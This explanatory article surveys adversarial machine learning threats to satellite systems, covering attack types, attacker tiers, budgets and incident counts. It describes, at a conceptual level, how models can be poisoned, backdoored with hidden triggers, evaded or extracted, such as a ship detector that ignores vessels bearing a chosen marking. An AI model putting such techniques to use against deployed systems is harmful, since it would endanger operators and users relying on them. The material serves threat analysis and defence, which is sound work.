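# Who would attack machine learning on satellites, and why

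## What machine learning do satellites use, and how can it be attacked?

Satellites carry telephone calls, navigation signals, weather data and military intelligence. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (Peled, Aizikovich and colleagues, 2023), a survey of satellite attacks since extended to 2026, puts the number of active satellites at about 4,867 in 2019 and more than 12,000 by 2025. Operators increasingly use machine learning for parts of this work. Machine learning is software that derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The result, called a model, might sort photographs, pick a clear radio frequency or flag a battery that is starting to fail.

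Adversarial machine learning covers attacks that make a model err, corrupt its training or extract what it contains. A threat actor is any person, group or organisation that might deliberately mount such an attack. Peled and colleagues sort threat actors into six tiers, from individuals to states. Their survey records more than 200 satellite incidents since 1962 and treats attacks on models separately from these incidents, as a possible future threat.

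### The parts of a satellite system

Engineers divide a satellite system into segments. The ground segment is everything on Earth that the operator uses to run the satellite, including the antennas, the mission control centre where staff plan the next day's photographs, and the computers that turn raw data into maps. The space segment is the satellite itself. The user segment is the customers' equipment, such as a ship's broadband terminal or the navigation receiver in a phone. Radio links join the segments. The operator sends commands up over these links, and the satellite sends down its data along with telemetry, the temperatures, voltages and positions that staff use to check whether the spacecraft is healthy.

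The satellite itself has two parts, the bus and the payload. The bus keeps the satellite running and includes the solar panels, batteries, thrusters and main computer. The payload carries out the mission; on an Earth-observation satellite, it is the camera. Payloads often contain other companies' software, and on many spacecraft the payload shares internal wiring with the bus. Peled and colleagues warn that an intruder could use a payload to reach the rest of the satellite.

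They also rate the ground segment among the most exposed and most often attacked parts of the system, because it connects to ordinary office networks and outside suppliers. Some operators no longer own antennas and instead rent time on them from cloud companies such as Amazon.

### What the models do, and where they run

Image analysis is the most advanced use of machine learning on satellites. In 2020 the European Space Agency (ESA) launched Φ-sat-1, an experiment aboard its FSSCat Earth-observation mission. Weber and Franke's *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* describes how a chip on the satellite filtered out cloud-covered pictures before transmission, which saved scarce radio capacity. Operators still usually send down huge batches of pictures and sift them on Earth, but onboard models now attempt more than cloud detection. In July 2026, Nield's *In a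 First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* reported that a satellite had identified what was in its view while in orbit.

Anti-jamming is much less mature. A jammer drowns a radio signal in noise, and a model can help by identifying free frequencies or choosing when to switch. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, a review that Shigol, Peled and colleagues presented in February 2026, found ground-based tests of models that classify the radio spectrum, but only simulations of agents that would decide on board how to avoid a jammer. One such design trains agents for a group of satellites together on the ground, then lets each satellite choose its own channel in flight.

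Beam scheduling is at a similar stage. A large communications satellite covers its territory with many narrow beams and cannot give them all full capacity at once, so it "hops" capacity from one area to another as demand shifts. In simulations, schedules produced by a learned model have carried more traffic with less delay than schedules based on fixed rules. Shigol and colleagues found no deployment in orbit, though satellites with movable beams, such as ESA's JoeySat, could run such a model later.

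Fault detection mostly happens on the ground. A typical model is trained on past temperatures, voltages and currents, and flags readings that depart from the pattern. According to the review, published performance is often overestimated, and operators treat the output as advice. A person therefore still decides whether to send a command to the satellite, which gives some protection against attackers as well as errors.

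Manoeuvre planning and scheduling also happen mainly in the ground segment, where models help to predict close approaches and divide up observation time. Neuraspace, for instance, sells machine learning for managing space traffic. Some of this automation does not use machine learning. ESA's Mars Express mission plans with MEXAR2, which Weber and Franke list as artificial intelligence. MEXAR2 uses constraint programming, so it has no training data to corrupt.

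Two demonstrations in 2026 moved this kind of decision onto the spacecraft. Shield AI and Sedaro validated an "AI pilot" aboard a satellite in low orbit (SatNews, *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy*, 2026). In November, Ubotica showed a satellite scheduling its own maritime surveillance (SatNews, *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance*, 2026). Neither is routine service, but onboard autonomy is no longer limited to simulation.

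### Data centres in orbit

Computers in orbit are now far more powerful than the one on Φ-sat-1. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched Starcloud-1, a spacecraft the size of a small fridge (O'Callaghan, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*). It carried an Nvidia H100, one of the graphics processing units (GPUs) used in AI data centres on Earth. Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, calls it the first data-centre-grade GPU to reach orbit; most other chips there are small processors built to save power. Starcloud says it has since trained a model in space, run a version of Google's Gemini there, and fine-tuned a model on the flight hardware.

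Google followed with Project Suncatcher. Its prototype satellite, built with the imaging company Planet, launched on 1 October 2026 on a shared SpaceX flight (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The satellite carries four tensor processing units, Google's own AI chips, to measure how they withstand vibration, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*). By the end of the month, a model running on those chips had returned its first response, which Beals called the project's "Hello World" milestone (2026, *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*).

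The rest has not launched yet. Starcloud has booked two eight-kilowatt satellites for 2027 to run models for customers that include US government agencies, and has asked regulators for permission to operate 88,000. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described a computing platform for use in orbit. SpaceX will build it into its planned Starmind satellites, and Wall (2026) notes in *The heart of Starmind* that other spacecraft may use it too. The Starmind system, Kyber Galaxy, combines 72 GPUs and is due to launch in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy*). In *Orbital Data Centers Are About To Be Put to the Test*, Kiplinger doubts that orbital data centers will spread beyond niche uses even in a decade or more, given the cost and the difficulty of shedding heat in a vacuum.

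In December 2026, an attacker would find large models in orbit on only a few experimental spacecraft. Most satellite machine learning runs on the ground or uses small models on board.

### How the attacks work

Weber and Franke distinguish training a model from operating it. During training, a learning algorithm processes old data, usually from the same mission or an earlier one. In operation, the trained model applies what it has learned to new data. Some systems keep learning from the data they handle in service, so an attacker who can influence that data can also influence later versions of the model.

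Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard terms. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure, its parameters (the numbers set during training) and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. An attacker who lacks knowledge of the target can also use a transfer attack, perfecting the attack on a similar model and then trying it on the target. This often works because models that learned similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes.

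Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. For example, someone might lay out a pattern on the ground that makes a cloud filter classify a clear picture as cloudy, so that the satellite discards it. The attacker needs access only to what the sensor records, such as a field or a radio frequency, and not to the satellite itself. Knowing the model's internals makes the attack more precise but isn't essential. Outsiders usually lack feedback, however. If nobody outside the operator can see which pictures the filter discarded, the attacker has to test the attack on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. Researchers have already demonstrated a related attack, Firefly, which fools automatic forest-fire detection by feeding it false sensor signals.

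Poisoning corrupts a model's training data or training process. Kaczmarek (2025), in *AI cybersecurity*, gives the example of an Earth-observation model trained on doctored data so that it reports certain targets where there are none. A poisoned fault detector might likewise treat a dangerous battery voltage as normal. The attacker needs a way to write to the training data or interfere with retraining, and for most satellites the data is stored and the retraining is done on the ground.

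A person can slip false images into a public collection without knowing the structure of every model that will later learn from it, so Thummala and colleagues are too strict in classing poisoning as a white-box attack. Shigol and colleagues count a black-box form of poisoning among the threats that recur most across satellite uses. Who could poison a model depends more on access to its training data than on knowledge of the model.

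A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. A ship detector with a backdoor could pass all its owners' tests and still miss any vessel with a particular marking on its deck. To plant the flaw, the attacker must reach the training data, the training process or the finished model file, and must later be able to place the trigger where the sensor will pick it up. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model's internals to plant the flaw through the data, but much more to edit a finished model.

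Model extraction is an attack that copies a model's behaviour by querying it and training an imitation on the results. A customer of an image-analysis service, for example, could submit many thousands of images and train a copy on the labels the service returned. The attacker needs no inside knowledge of the model but must be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, so a model that runs only on the satellite, where outsiders can't see its outputs, is a poor target. Kaczmarek points out that the harm goes beyond theft, because the attacker can also search the copy for inputs that cause errors in the original.

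Model inversion uses a model to recover information about its training data. If an agency trained a detector on secret photographs, an attacker might recover some features of the places in them. Sources disagree about what access the attacker needs. Thummala and colleagues class model inversion as a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's parameters, whereas Weber and Franke describe attackers who send the model carefully built queries and draw conclusions from its replies. Both routes are possible in principle, but knowing the parameters makes inversion easier.

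In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out only whether a particular record was in the training set. If a picture of a naval base was in the set, that would suggest somebody had been watching the base. The attacker needs a candidate record and the ability to query the model, but not access to its internals. The attack is easier if the model reports its confidence, because the attacker can vary an input until the confidence reaches its maximum, a sign that the input matches something in the training set. Shigol and colleagues consider the threat to secrecy real but say that it rarely affects operations directly.

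A resource exhaustion attack makes a model do needless work until its answers come too late or the satellite runs short of power. For example, an image that produces thousands of false candidate ships could stall an onboard ship detector. The attack matters most where timing is tight, as in beam scheduling, and less for a program that reviews telemetry in overnight batches. An attacker can overload the model through its inputs, without full knowledge of the model, or through commands to the spacecraft, which is far harder.

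This list excludes jamming because noise on a radio link attacks the link, whether or not a model processes the signal. Jamming becomes adversarial machine learning when the jammer shapes the noise to exploit how an anti-jamming model has learned to respond.

### How a satellite's design changes its exposure

The same attack can be serious on one spacecraft and pointless on another. Thummala and colleagues propose six design parameters to explain the difference: the mission and its context, resource limits, how the model learns, how the spacecraft stores it, access to the command system, and the model's exposure to outsiders.

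The usefulness of an attack depends on the mission. For example, the Falcon 9 rocket lands itself on a ship at sea. An attacker who altered the markings on the deck might mislead a vision system that guides the landing, but extracting that system's training data would gain the attacker very little and wouldn't affect the landing.

A bigger difference between satellites and data centres on Earth is that satellites have little power and memory and must be light. Engineers therefore shrink onboard models, and a smaller model may fail on inputs that a larger one would have handled. The paper describes a hypothetical collision-avoidance model tuned for speed over accuracy; an attacker who knew this could present objects that only a slower, more careful analysis would classify correctly. Limited power also makes resource-exhaustion attacks that drain energy worth trying, which they seldom are against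 a data centre on the electricity grid. When a satellite can send down only part of its data, staff may also take a long time to notice that a model's output has gone wrong.

The H100 on Starcloud-1 weakens the part of this argument about small models, though so far only for a handful of spacecraft. The part about power still holds, because even eight kilowatts, which is a lot for a satellite, is very little for a data centre. Every needless calculation also produces heat that the spacecraft must radiate away.

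How a model is trained determines where an attacker needs access. Operators have traditionally trained models on the ground and loaded them before launch. An intruder who tampers with such a model in the developer's office doesn't need to reach the satellite, because the operator will load the flawed model onto it. Kaczmarek gives several reasons why the flaw is hard to remove afterwards: uplink bandwidth is limited, spare memory is scarce, a failed update could cripple the spacecraft, and satellites often operate for more than 15 years. That lifespan is more typical of large satellites than of those in low-orbit constellations, which operators replace much sooner. A flaw in a short-lived satellite has less time to do harm, unless the operator copies the same model into its replacement.

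Training on board gives attackers other routes. In federated learning, each satellite in a group trains on its own data and shares only its changes to the common model, so a single compromised satellite could pass a poisoned change to all the rest. Thummala and colleagues expected onboard training to become standard "in the coming decades". Starcloud reported having done it by August 2026, and although this was one company's experiment, onboard training may become standard sooner than they forecast.

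Attackers could also tamper with stored settings and models, though this is a smaller concern. Spacecraft keep settings in a slow, durable memory chip and large models on solid-state drives. Changing a single stored threshold could stop a fault alarm from going off without altering the model that supplies its input, and an attacker could swap or corrupt an entire model on the drives. If satellites came to fetch their models from a shared orbital data centre, one poisoned file there could reach many of them.

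Satellites are becoming more exposed to outsiders for commercial reasons. They used to be one-off designs, so an attack on one was unlikely to work on the next. Now many share open-source flight software such as NASA's core Flight System, and their builders often train models on similar data, which makes transfer attacks more likely to work. Orbital data centres will add to the exposure, because paying customers, or anyone else who can query a model there, will have the access needed to extract it without using an antenna.

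The last parameter, access to the command system, can make the others irrelevant. Rented ground stations may put that access within reach of more people, since remote users can now work with antennas that were once restricted to a single operator. An intruder who can send valid commands does not need patterns on the ground or thousands of queries. Thummala and colleagues expect such a person to poison the model directly or erase it, and their simulated attacks assume access to the spacecraft's software. The same intruder could also shut down the payload or waste the fuel, so attacking the model makes sense mainly for someone who wants the damage to look like an ordinary fault.

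## Who are the possible attackers, and what can each afford?

Peled and colleagues sorted attackers into six tiers by their capabilities, and Shigol and colleagues later applied this model to machine learning.

### The six tiers

Peled and colleagues order the tiers by expected capability, resources and potential harm. Tier 1 contains lone hackers and small activist groups with ordinary equipment, public tools and little money. They want fame, a chance to experiment or attention for a cause.

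Tier 2 consists of commercial competitors, which might want to steal a rival's technology, disrupt its service or profit from fraud. They have steady funding, but they can be sued and have reputations to lose. Terrorists, in tier 3, worry less about the law or about hurting bystanders, but they usually lack technical expertise and have little access to the supply chain.

Tier 4 is insiders: employees, contractors and suppliers who misuse legitimate access to networks, ground systems or factories. They might corrupt data, steal technology or sabotage a mission. Tier 5 is organised criminals, who want money from fraud, extortion or selling access. They can buy advanced tools and work with insiders. Tier 6 is states, which pursue military and intelligence goals and may have classified tools, influence over suppliers and weapons that disable satellites without striking them.

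Shigol and colleagues keep the tiers in the same order and assign attacks on models to each. For instance, they expect individuals to attempt only surface-level manipulation, and states to use stealthy poisoning and tampered hardware. They also link poisoning to competitors who want a rival's product to perform worse, and evasion to states that want to disrupt communications or control. These links are based on motive, not recorded attacks. Evasion can be as simple as a pattern on the ground, so attackers other than states can use it too.

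### Twenty capabilities

Peled and colleagues compare the tiers by judging how easily each could obtain 20 capabilities. Seven of these concern radio. Five involve transmitting in a particular band: VHF and low UHF (used by weather satellites), L (used by GPS and satellite phones), S, X and Ka. The sixth is control over the timing of signals, which matters where a system locates a transmitter by when its signals arrive. The seventh is receiving and decoding other people's signals.

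The next two capabilities are a laser for jamming or eavesdropping and a device that produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics. Five more are means of physical attack: a high-powered laser, a high-powered microwave weapon, control of a satellite that could ram or damage another, a missile and a nuclear weapon. Two others are ways to reach orbit, either independently or through a contact at a launch company.

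The last four are access to a satellite network, access to a ground station, an insider at the operator, and an insider at a supplier. Attackers can get the first two of these without breaking in. Peled and colleagues count paying for a satellite service as network access and renting a cloud company's antennas as ground-station access.

The table shows which tiers they credit with at least partial access to each capability.

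| Capability | 1. Individuals, activists | 2. Competitors | 3. Terrorists | 4. Insiders | 5. Organised criminals | 6. States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven radio capabilities | Some | Some | Some | None | Some | Some |
| Laser for jamming or eavesdropping | None | Some | Some | None | Some | Some |
| Electromagnetic pulse | None | Some | Some | None | Some | Some |
| High-powered laser | None | Some | None | Some | Some | Some |
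| High-powered microwave | None | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Control of a satellite | None | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Missile | None | None | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Nuclear weapon | None | None | None | None | None | Some |
| Independent launch | None | None | None | None | Some | Some |
| Contact at a launch company | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Access to a satellite network | Some | Some | None | None | Some | Some |
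| Access to a ground station | Some | Some | None | Some | Some | Some |
| Insider at the operator | None | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Insider at a supplier | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |

Many of the items on this list can't be used to target a model specifically. A missile, for example, destroys the whole satellite along with its software. Radio transmitters are useful against models that process radio signals, as in anti-jamming, and access to ground stations, staff and suppliers is useful against nearly every model. But the list leaves out skill in machine learning, the ability to query a model and a way to write to its training data. An attacker can also lay out a misleading pattern for a camera without any of the 20 items listed.

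### Does the order hold up?

If any access at all counts, individuals have 11 of the 20 capabilities, competitors 17, terrorists 15, insiders 8, organised criminals 19 and states all 20. This count is crude because it gives a radio the same weight as a nuclear weapon, but it shows that a higher tier doesn't always have everything a lower one has.

Insiders fit the scale worst. Peled and colleagues rate an insider at the satellite operator as having no radio capability and no access to the satellite network, though that person's job may be to run the network. They also say the same insider has some access to missiles and high-powered lasers, which might be true of an officer in a military space force but not of an engineer at a company that sells satellite pictures. The argument for ranking insiders above terrorists and competitors is their access, since an engineer who is already allowed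 to change a model or its training data has little need for the other capabilities on the list.

In the scheme, insiders are both a tier of attacker and a capability that other tiers can acquire. Every tier above the first has some chance of recruiting an insider at the operator, so an insider may be the attacker or may give a competitor or a state access.

The rating for organised criminals looks too generous. They are rated as having missiles, independent launch and every other capability except nuclear weapons. Competitors are rated as having no independent launch, yet SpaceX competes with other satellite operators and flies its own rockets. The incident record doesn't obviously support the high rating for criminals either. Peled and colleagues say many of the incidents they collected can be matched to individuals, insiders and states, and they don't mention criminals there.

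*SOK*, an earlier survey of satellite security (Pavur and Martinovic, 2020), reported that a fully assembled one-kilogram satellite cost as little as $16,000 and that launch to low orbit had fallen below $2,000 a kilogram. A successful criminal group could pay for both, but it couldn't plausibly pay to develop a rocket, which costs far more. According to Peled and colleagues, most launch companies don't let individuals launch customised satellites, so a rich gang would probably find it harder to get permission than money.

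The ratings for terrorists are also odd, because they list some access to missiles but none to a satellite network or ground station, even though lone hackers are rated as having access to both and both are for sale. A provider's customer checks might keep out a known terrorist group, but the group could use a front company to get round them.

### How others classify attackers

Pavur and Martinovic drew on two older lists. Chatham House, a British think tank, named four kinds of attacker in 2016: states seeking military advantage, criminals seeking money, terrorists seeking recognition and individual hackers proving their skill. The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), where national space agencies agree on technical standards, adds foreign intelligence services, activists, competitors, agency insiders and business partners. Together, the two lists include every kind of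 attacker in the six tiers.

Pavur and Martinovic identify nine kinds of attacker. They rate the technical capability of militaries, intelligence agencies, industry insiders and parts suppliers as high, that of organised criminals and competitors as moderate, and that of terrorists, individuals and activists as low. This contradicts the six-tier order of Peled and colleagues in two places. Competitors rank above terrorists, which agrees better with Peled and colleagues' capability table than their tier numbers do. Insiders rank above organised criminals and level with states.

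A second table by Pavur and Martinovic is more useful for machine learning because it separates ability from motive. For each of the nine attackers and 16 kinds of attack, it marks whether the attacker is probably able and willing, able but not interested, interested but short of means, or neither. They judge corporate insiders able and willing to corrupt data on the ground, but short of the means to plant a hardware backdoor. Hardware suppliers could plant the backdoor and might want to, but have neither the means nor the wish to corrupt ground data. An insider at the operator would therefore be more likely to tamper with a model's retraining, and a supplier more likely to compromise the chip the model runs on. The six-tier model puts both in tier 4.

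The entry closest to evasion is false sensor input. Pavur and Martinovic think only militaries are both able and willing to attempt it. They consider intelligence agencies and competitors able but uninterested, and everyone else neither able nor interested. But their example is a faked infrared signature, which is harder to produce than a printed pattern or a painted decoy, so more people than they suggest could probably now try to fool a model that reads ordinary photographs.

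Both surveys also rely on public information. Pavur and Martinovic used only English-language sources and found very few that assess American and European offensive capabilities in depth. They warn of a Western bias in who counts as a threat. Peled and colleagues warn that their collection may overrepresent incidents involving Western operators and attacks on signals.

The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space, runs SPARTA, a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft. SPARTA's *Threat Levels to Space Systems* has seven tiers, from "script kiddies" who run other people's hacking tools out of boredom to the most capable states. Insiders are in tier IV here too, but their listed skills range from "very low" to "very high", so they don't fit at any one level. Their listed motives include having none, since some insiders help an attacker unwittingly.

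Unlike the six-tier model, SPARTA also divides states among several tiers. Disorganised states share tier III with small hacker teams, better-organised ones share tier V with large criminal groups, and only the strongest states occupy the top two tiers. This is more realistic than putting every government in a single tier. The tiers are meant to help engineers decide how much protection to buy. For example, a cheap 90-day mission might defend against tiers I to III and accept that an attacker from a higher tier could end it.

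Peled and colleagues cite guidance from the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), the CCSDS, and the American standards agency NIST for separating who attacks from how they attack. The separation is useful because attackers can gain new capabilities. When launch gets cheaper or a hacking tool leaks, their capability ratings change, but the list of attackers can stay the same.

Lin, Abney and colleagues (2024), in *Outer Space Cyberattacks*, use their ICARUS matrix to generate attack scenarios, not to rank attackers by strength. The matrix can produce more than 4 million distinct prompts, and they describe 42 scenarios to start with. They argue that public discussion keeps returning to a few generic cases, such as a hacked satellite or a jammed signal, and that defenders who plan only for those will be surprised. The matrix can help an operator notice an attacker it had overlooked,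 but it doesn't estimate how likely each combination is, so it can't help the operator decide whether to spend money defending against that attacker.

### What an operation costs

None of the rankings above gives a sum of money for any tier. The American research organisation RAND (2024) does so in a study of how to prevent the theft of a model's weights, meaning its parameters. RAND consulted 32 experts and defined five levels of what it calls operational capacity. Each level describes a single operation rather than the organisation behind it, so the same skilled hacking group can be at level 3 for a target it cares about and at level 2 for one it doesn't.

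| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Leading criminal hackers, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, insiders |
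| 4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The leading states can run more than 100 operations a year at level 4, but only a handful at level 5. Unlike the six tiers, each level includes the capacities of all the levels below it. Insiders are again the exception, because RAND puts them at level 3 for the access they start with, although they have much less money and expertise than a team of ten professionals.

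Tiers 2 to 5 of the six-tier model thus all fall at level 3, with industrial spies in place of competitors. RAND groups them because a robust defence against any of them takes a similar investment, even though some of the measures differ. This may be why the rankings disagree about the middle of the scale. Competitors, terrorists, insiders and criminals differ in what they want and where they can get in, which a single scale of strength can't show. Only the best-funded terrorists belong at level 3, though. A small cell with a few thousand dollars would be at level 1 or 2.

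RAND warns against relying too heavily on the price of an attack by a state. If a way of breaking into a web browser costs $500,000 to find, a state that has already found one can use it again for much less. Spending also varies widely between states, and even a poor state can spend a lot. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea devotes $400 million to $800 million to its cyber operations. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so known incidents are a poor guide to what the best-resourced states do.

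Even attackers at the lowest level can do a lot with little money. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's framework to the theft of AI companies' technical know-how and asked experts to rate each method of attack at each level. The experts thought several methods were feasible even at level 1, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised software suppliers. These methods require little skill and succeed mainly because the defender has been careless.

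Surprisingly, the capability table gives lone hackers some access to a supplier. Part of the explanation is that much AI software is built from open-source components, and an outsider can try to distribute a poisoned one. Tampering with hardware is much harder because it takes physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a sustained presence, which the experts thought was beyond most attackers at levels 1 and 2.

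RAND designed its levels for AI companies, and its 2024 study leaves out the poisoning of training data because that is an unlikely way to steal weights. Its estimates of which attacks would succeed therefore can't be applied directly to satellites. Its budgets are more applicable, since a team of ten costs about the same whatever it attacks, although some attacks on satellites also need radio equipment.

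### Matching attackers to attacks on models

For several attacks on a model, money hardly limits who can carry them out. A hobbyist and an intelligence agency can both buy access to an image-analysis service and query it, or add false pictures to a public collection. The agency can keep the attack going for longer, hide it better and combine it with inside knowledge.

The table below pairs the budget RAND gives each tier of attacker with the attacks that Shigol and colleagues expect from that tier. Entries marked "inferred" are based on what each attack requires and the access described above, and appear in neither source. Each budget is for a single operation.

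| Attacker | Likely budget | Access | Feasible attacks on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and activists | Up to $10,000 (for activists, inferred) | Public datasets, paid services, anything a camera can see (inferred) | Surface-level manipulation; false images in public training data (inferred) |
| Competitors | Up to $1 million; more for a large company (inferred) | Customer accounts and shared suppliers (inferred) | Theft of a model; poisoned datasets; extraction through queries (inferred) |
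| Terrorists | Up to $1 million for the best funded; a few thousand dollars for a small cell (inferred) | Radio links and the scene in front of a sensor (inferred) | False sensor signals; input designed to mislead a model |
| Insiders | Little beyond their own time (inferred) | The operator's networks, ground systems or supply chain | Backdoors; leaked data; tampering with retraining |
| Organised criminals | Up to $1 million | Recruited insiders and compromised suppliers | Data theft; disruption for hire; theft of a model for resale (inferred) |
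| States | Up to $10 million as a matter of routine; up to $1 billion for a top priority | Supply chains, intercepted communications and access built up over decades | Stealthy poisoning; model inversion; compromised hardware; everything listed for the other tiers (inferred) |

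## Has anyone attacked machine learning on a satellite, and if not, why not?

As of August 2026, Peled and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed satellite incident in which anyone had explicitly identified an attack on a model as the root cause. They infer the threat from the models satellites already use and from attacks on models elsewhere. Their statement doesn't cover attacks that operators kept secret, or attacks in which fooling a model was only a step towards something else. How much the absence of cases means therefore depends on how researchers collect satellite incidents and whether their collections would include an attack on a model.

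### More than 200 incidents

Peled and colleagues built their collection over four years. They started from earlier academic lists and the annual *Space Threat Assessment* reports from 2020 to 2025, then checked each case against other sources where they could. They include both suspected and confirmed attacks, whether by hacking, jamming or physical means, but not ordinary technical failures, accidental outages or purely theoretical attacks.

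The survey counts a long campaign as one episode, even if, for example, false navigation signals mislead many flights over the same region in the same period. Peled and colleagues accept that this may undercount repeated attacks, but it keeps several reports of the same activity from inflating the total.

The survey lists few incidents from the 1960s and 1970s, mostly states jamming broadcasts. Hijackers began inserting their own broadcasts in the 1980s, and in the 2010s state-sponsored hackers targeted ground stations and mission control networks. The 2020s already have more incidents than any earlier decade, though some of the increase is probably due to there being more satellites and closer press attention. Over the whole period, attackers most often targeted radio links, followed by the ground segment, and the usual result was a loss of service.

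Some known tactics come close to an attack on a model. Peled and colleagues point out that painted decoys can corrupt the analysis of satellite pictures without anyone touching the satellite. But a fake aircraft painted on a runway might fool a human analyst, a model or both, and the picture doesn't show which the painter intended. False navigation signals are similarly ambiguous. They could mislead a model that uses a satellite's position as an input, but the survey would still list the case as spoofing (sending false signals). Models may therefore have processed hostile inputs during incidents already on the list, even if nobody was targeting the models.

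### Counting the attacks that hackers announce

Clémence Poirier, who studies cyber defence at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, searches Telegram channels, criminal forums and other open sources for cyber operations against the space sector. The sector includes companies, agencies and suppliers as well as satellites. Each of her counts covers a few years at most, compared with six decades for the survey.

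Her report *Hacking the Cosmos* (2024) covers the war in Ukraine from February 2022 to September 2024 but leaves out the best-known case, the attack on Viasat's satellite network just before the invasion. She found 124 other operations against 57 organisations, including NASA, Boeing and Starlink, as she recounts in Via Satellite's *Trawling Hacker Forums Uncovers Crucial Information on Space Cyber Attacks*. By mid-2025 her count for the war had risen to about 170.

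According to The Jerusalem Post, she counted 237 operations for the Gaza war by 73 threat actors, only one of which supported Israel. The newspaper dates the count from the outbreak of war in October 2023, but *Cyber warfare in space* (2025), another news report on the same study, dates it from January 2023 to July 2025.

*Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025* (Poirier, 2026) counts 407 cyberattacks that year. *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that none of them touched a satellite in orbit and explains that the sector's weak point is on the ground. In Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026), her latest count, Poirier identifies at least 25 operations in the first two months of the war that began in February 2026, and says this is probably an undercount. The attackers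 again got in through ground systems and office networks, and no satellite in orbit seems to have been harmed.

| Conflict or year | Period | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|
| War in Ukraine | February 2022 to September 2024 | 124 |
| Gaza war | To July 2025 | 237 |
| 2025, all causes | January to December 2025 | 407 |
| Iran war of 2026 | 28 February to 30 April 2026 | At least 25 |

These figures can't be added together, because the Gaza count and the 2025 count both cover the first half of 2025.

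Poirier also gives different figures for June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought for 12 days. Soon afterwards, she reported in Via Satellite (2025) that threat actors had claimed 67 operations in less than 15 days from Israel's first strikes on 13 June. Her 2026 article gives "more than 67" for the war, and the Gaza study gives 72 for one month. The most likely explanation is that 67 covers the war and its immediate aftermath while 72 covers all of June, which would leave about five operations for the rest of the month. Attacks that came to light later could also account for some of the difference.

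Most of these operations were minor. In the Gaza study, 71% were distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, and only 3% were intrusions. The Jerusalem Post reports that the two most frequent targets were the Israeli defence companies Rafael, with 36 attacks, and Elbit Systems, with 28. Attackers mostly chose such companies because they make military equipment, not because of their work in space. During the June 2025 war, the attacks on company websites didn't disrupt any space system. Different criteria explain how one researcher found 407 operations in a year while Peled and colleagues found little more than 200 incidents in six decades. Peled and colleagues only count incidents with a clear connection to satellites and some operational or security relevance, which would probably exclude many flooded websites.

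Claims by hackers also need checking. A group called GhostSec said it had broken into ten satellite terminals belonging to the Israeli military but didn't explain how, and Via Satellite treats the claim as unverified. Other groups passed off old leaks as new ones. Some websites that hackers claimed to have knocked offline may have gone down because of a large Google outage at the same time. The evidence is better for 23 attacks by a group called Mr.Hamza, because a public tool that tests whether websites are reachable supports its claims. Kratos, an American defence company that was one of the targets, says the group claimed to have targeted 25 aerospace organisations.

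The trend in attacks is less clear than headlines can suggest. *Space Sector Faces 400% Surge in Cyberattacks Amid Iran War, Experts Say* (Bernstein, 2026) reports a dramatic rise in the pace and sophistication of attacks. Poirier agrees that the attacks became more sophisticated, but she found fewer of them than in the June 2025 war. The percentage depends on the starting point, so the same two months could show a surge over a quiet period and a fall from June 2025.

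Poirier's method works best on attackers who want an audience, which is its main weakness for studying attacks on machine learning. Hacktivists, people who hack for a political or social cause, announce their attacks largely because they want publicity. A company that copied a rival's image-analysis model through paid queries would have no reason to mention it on Telegram. Pro-Israeli groups may be nearly absent from the Gaza count for a similar reason, since, according to the study, they might have worked in secret.

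### Filling in what the reports leave out

Public reports usually describe the result of an attack but give little detail about how it was done. *Characterizing Cyber Attacks against Space Infrastructures with Missing Data* (Ear, Castanon Remy and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Space systems have too few sensors that could record an intrusion, governments classify much of the information, and many accounts come from journalists instead of forensic investigators.

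Ear and colleagues collected 108 attacks, 72 from four public datasets and 36 from their own search. They describe an attack as a chain of steps that starts with getting into a system, often continues with moving through it, and ends with achieving a goal. Where steps were missing from a report, they tried to reconstruct them using techniques from two catalogues, SPARTA for spacecraft and ATT&CK for ordinary computer networks. For example, if a report mentions only that someone replaced a satellite broadcast, the goal is known, but the attacker could have reached it through several techniques, each of which produces a different chain.

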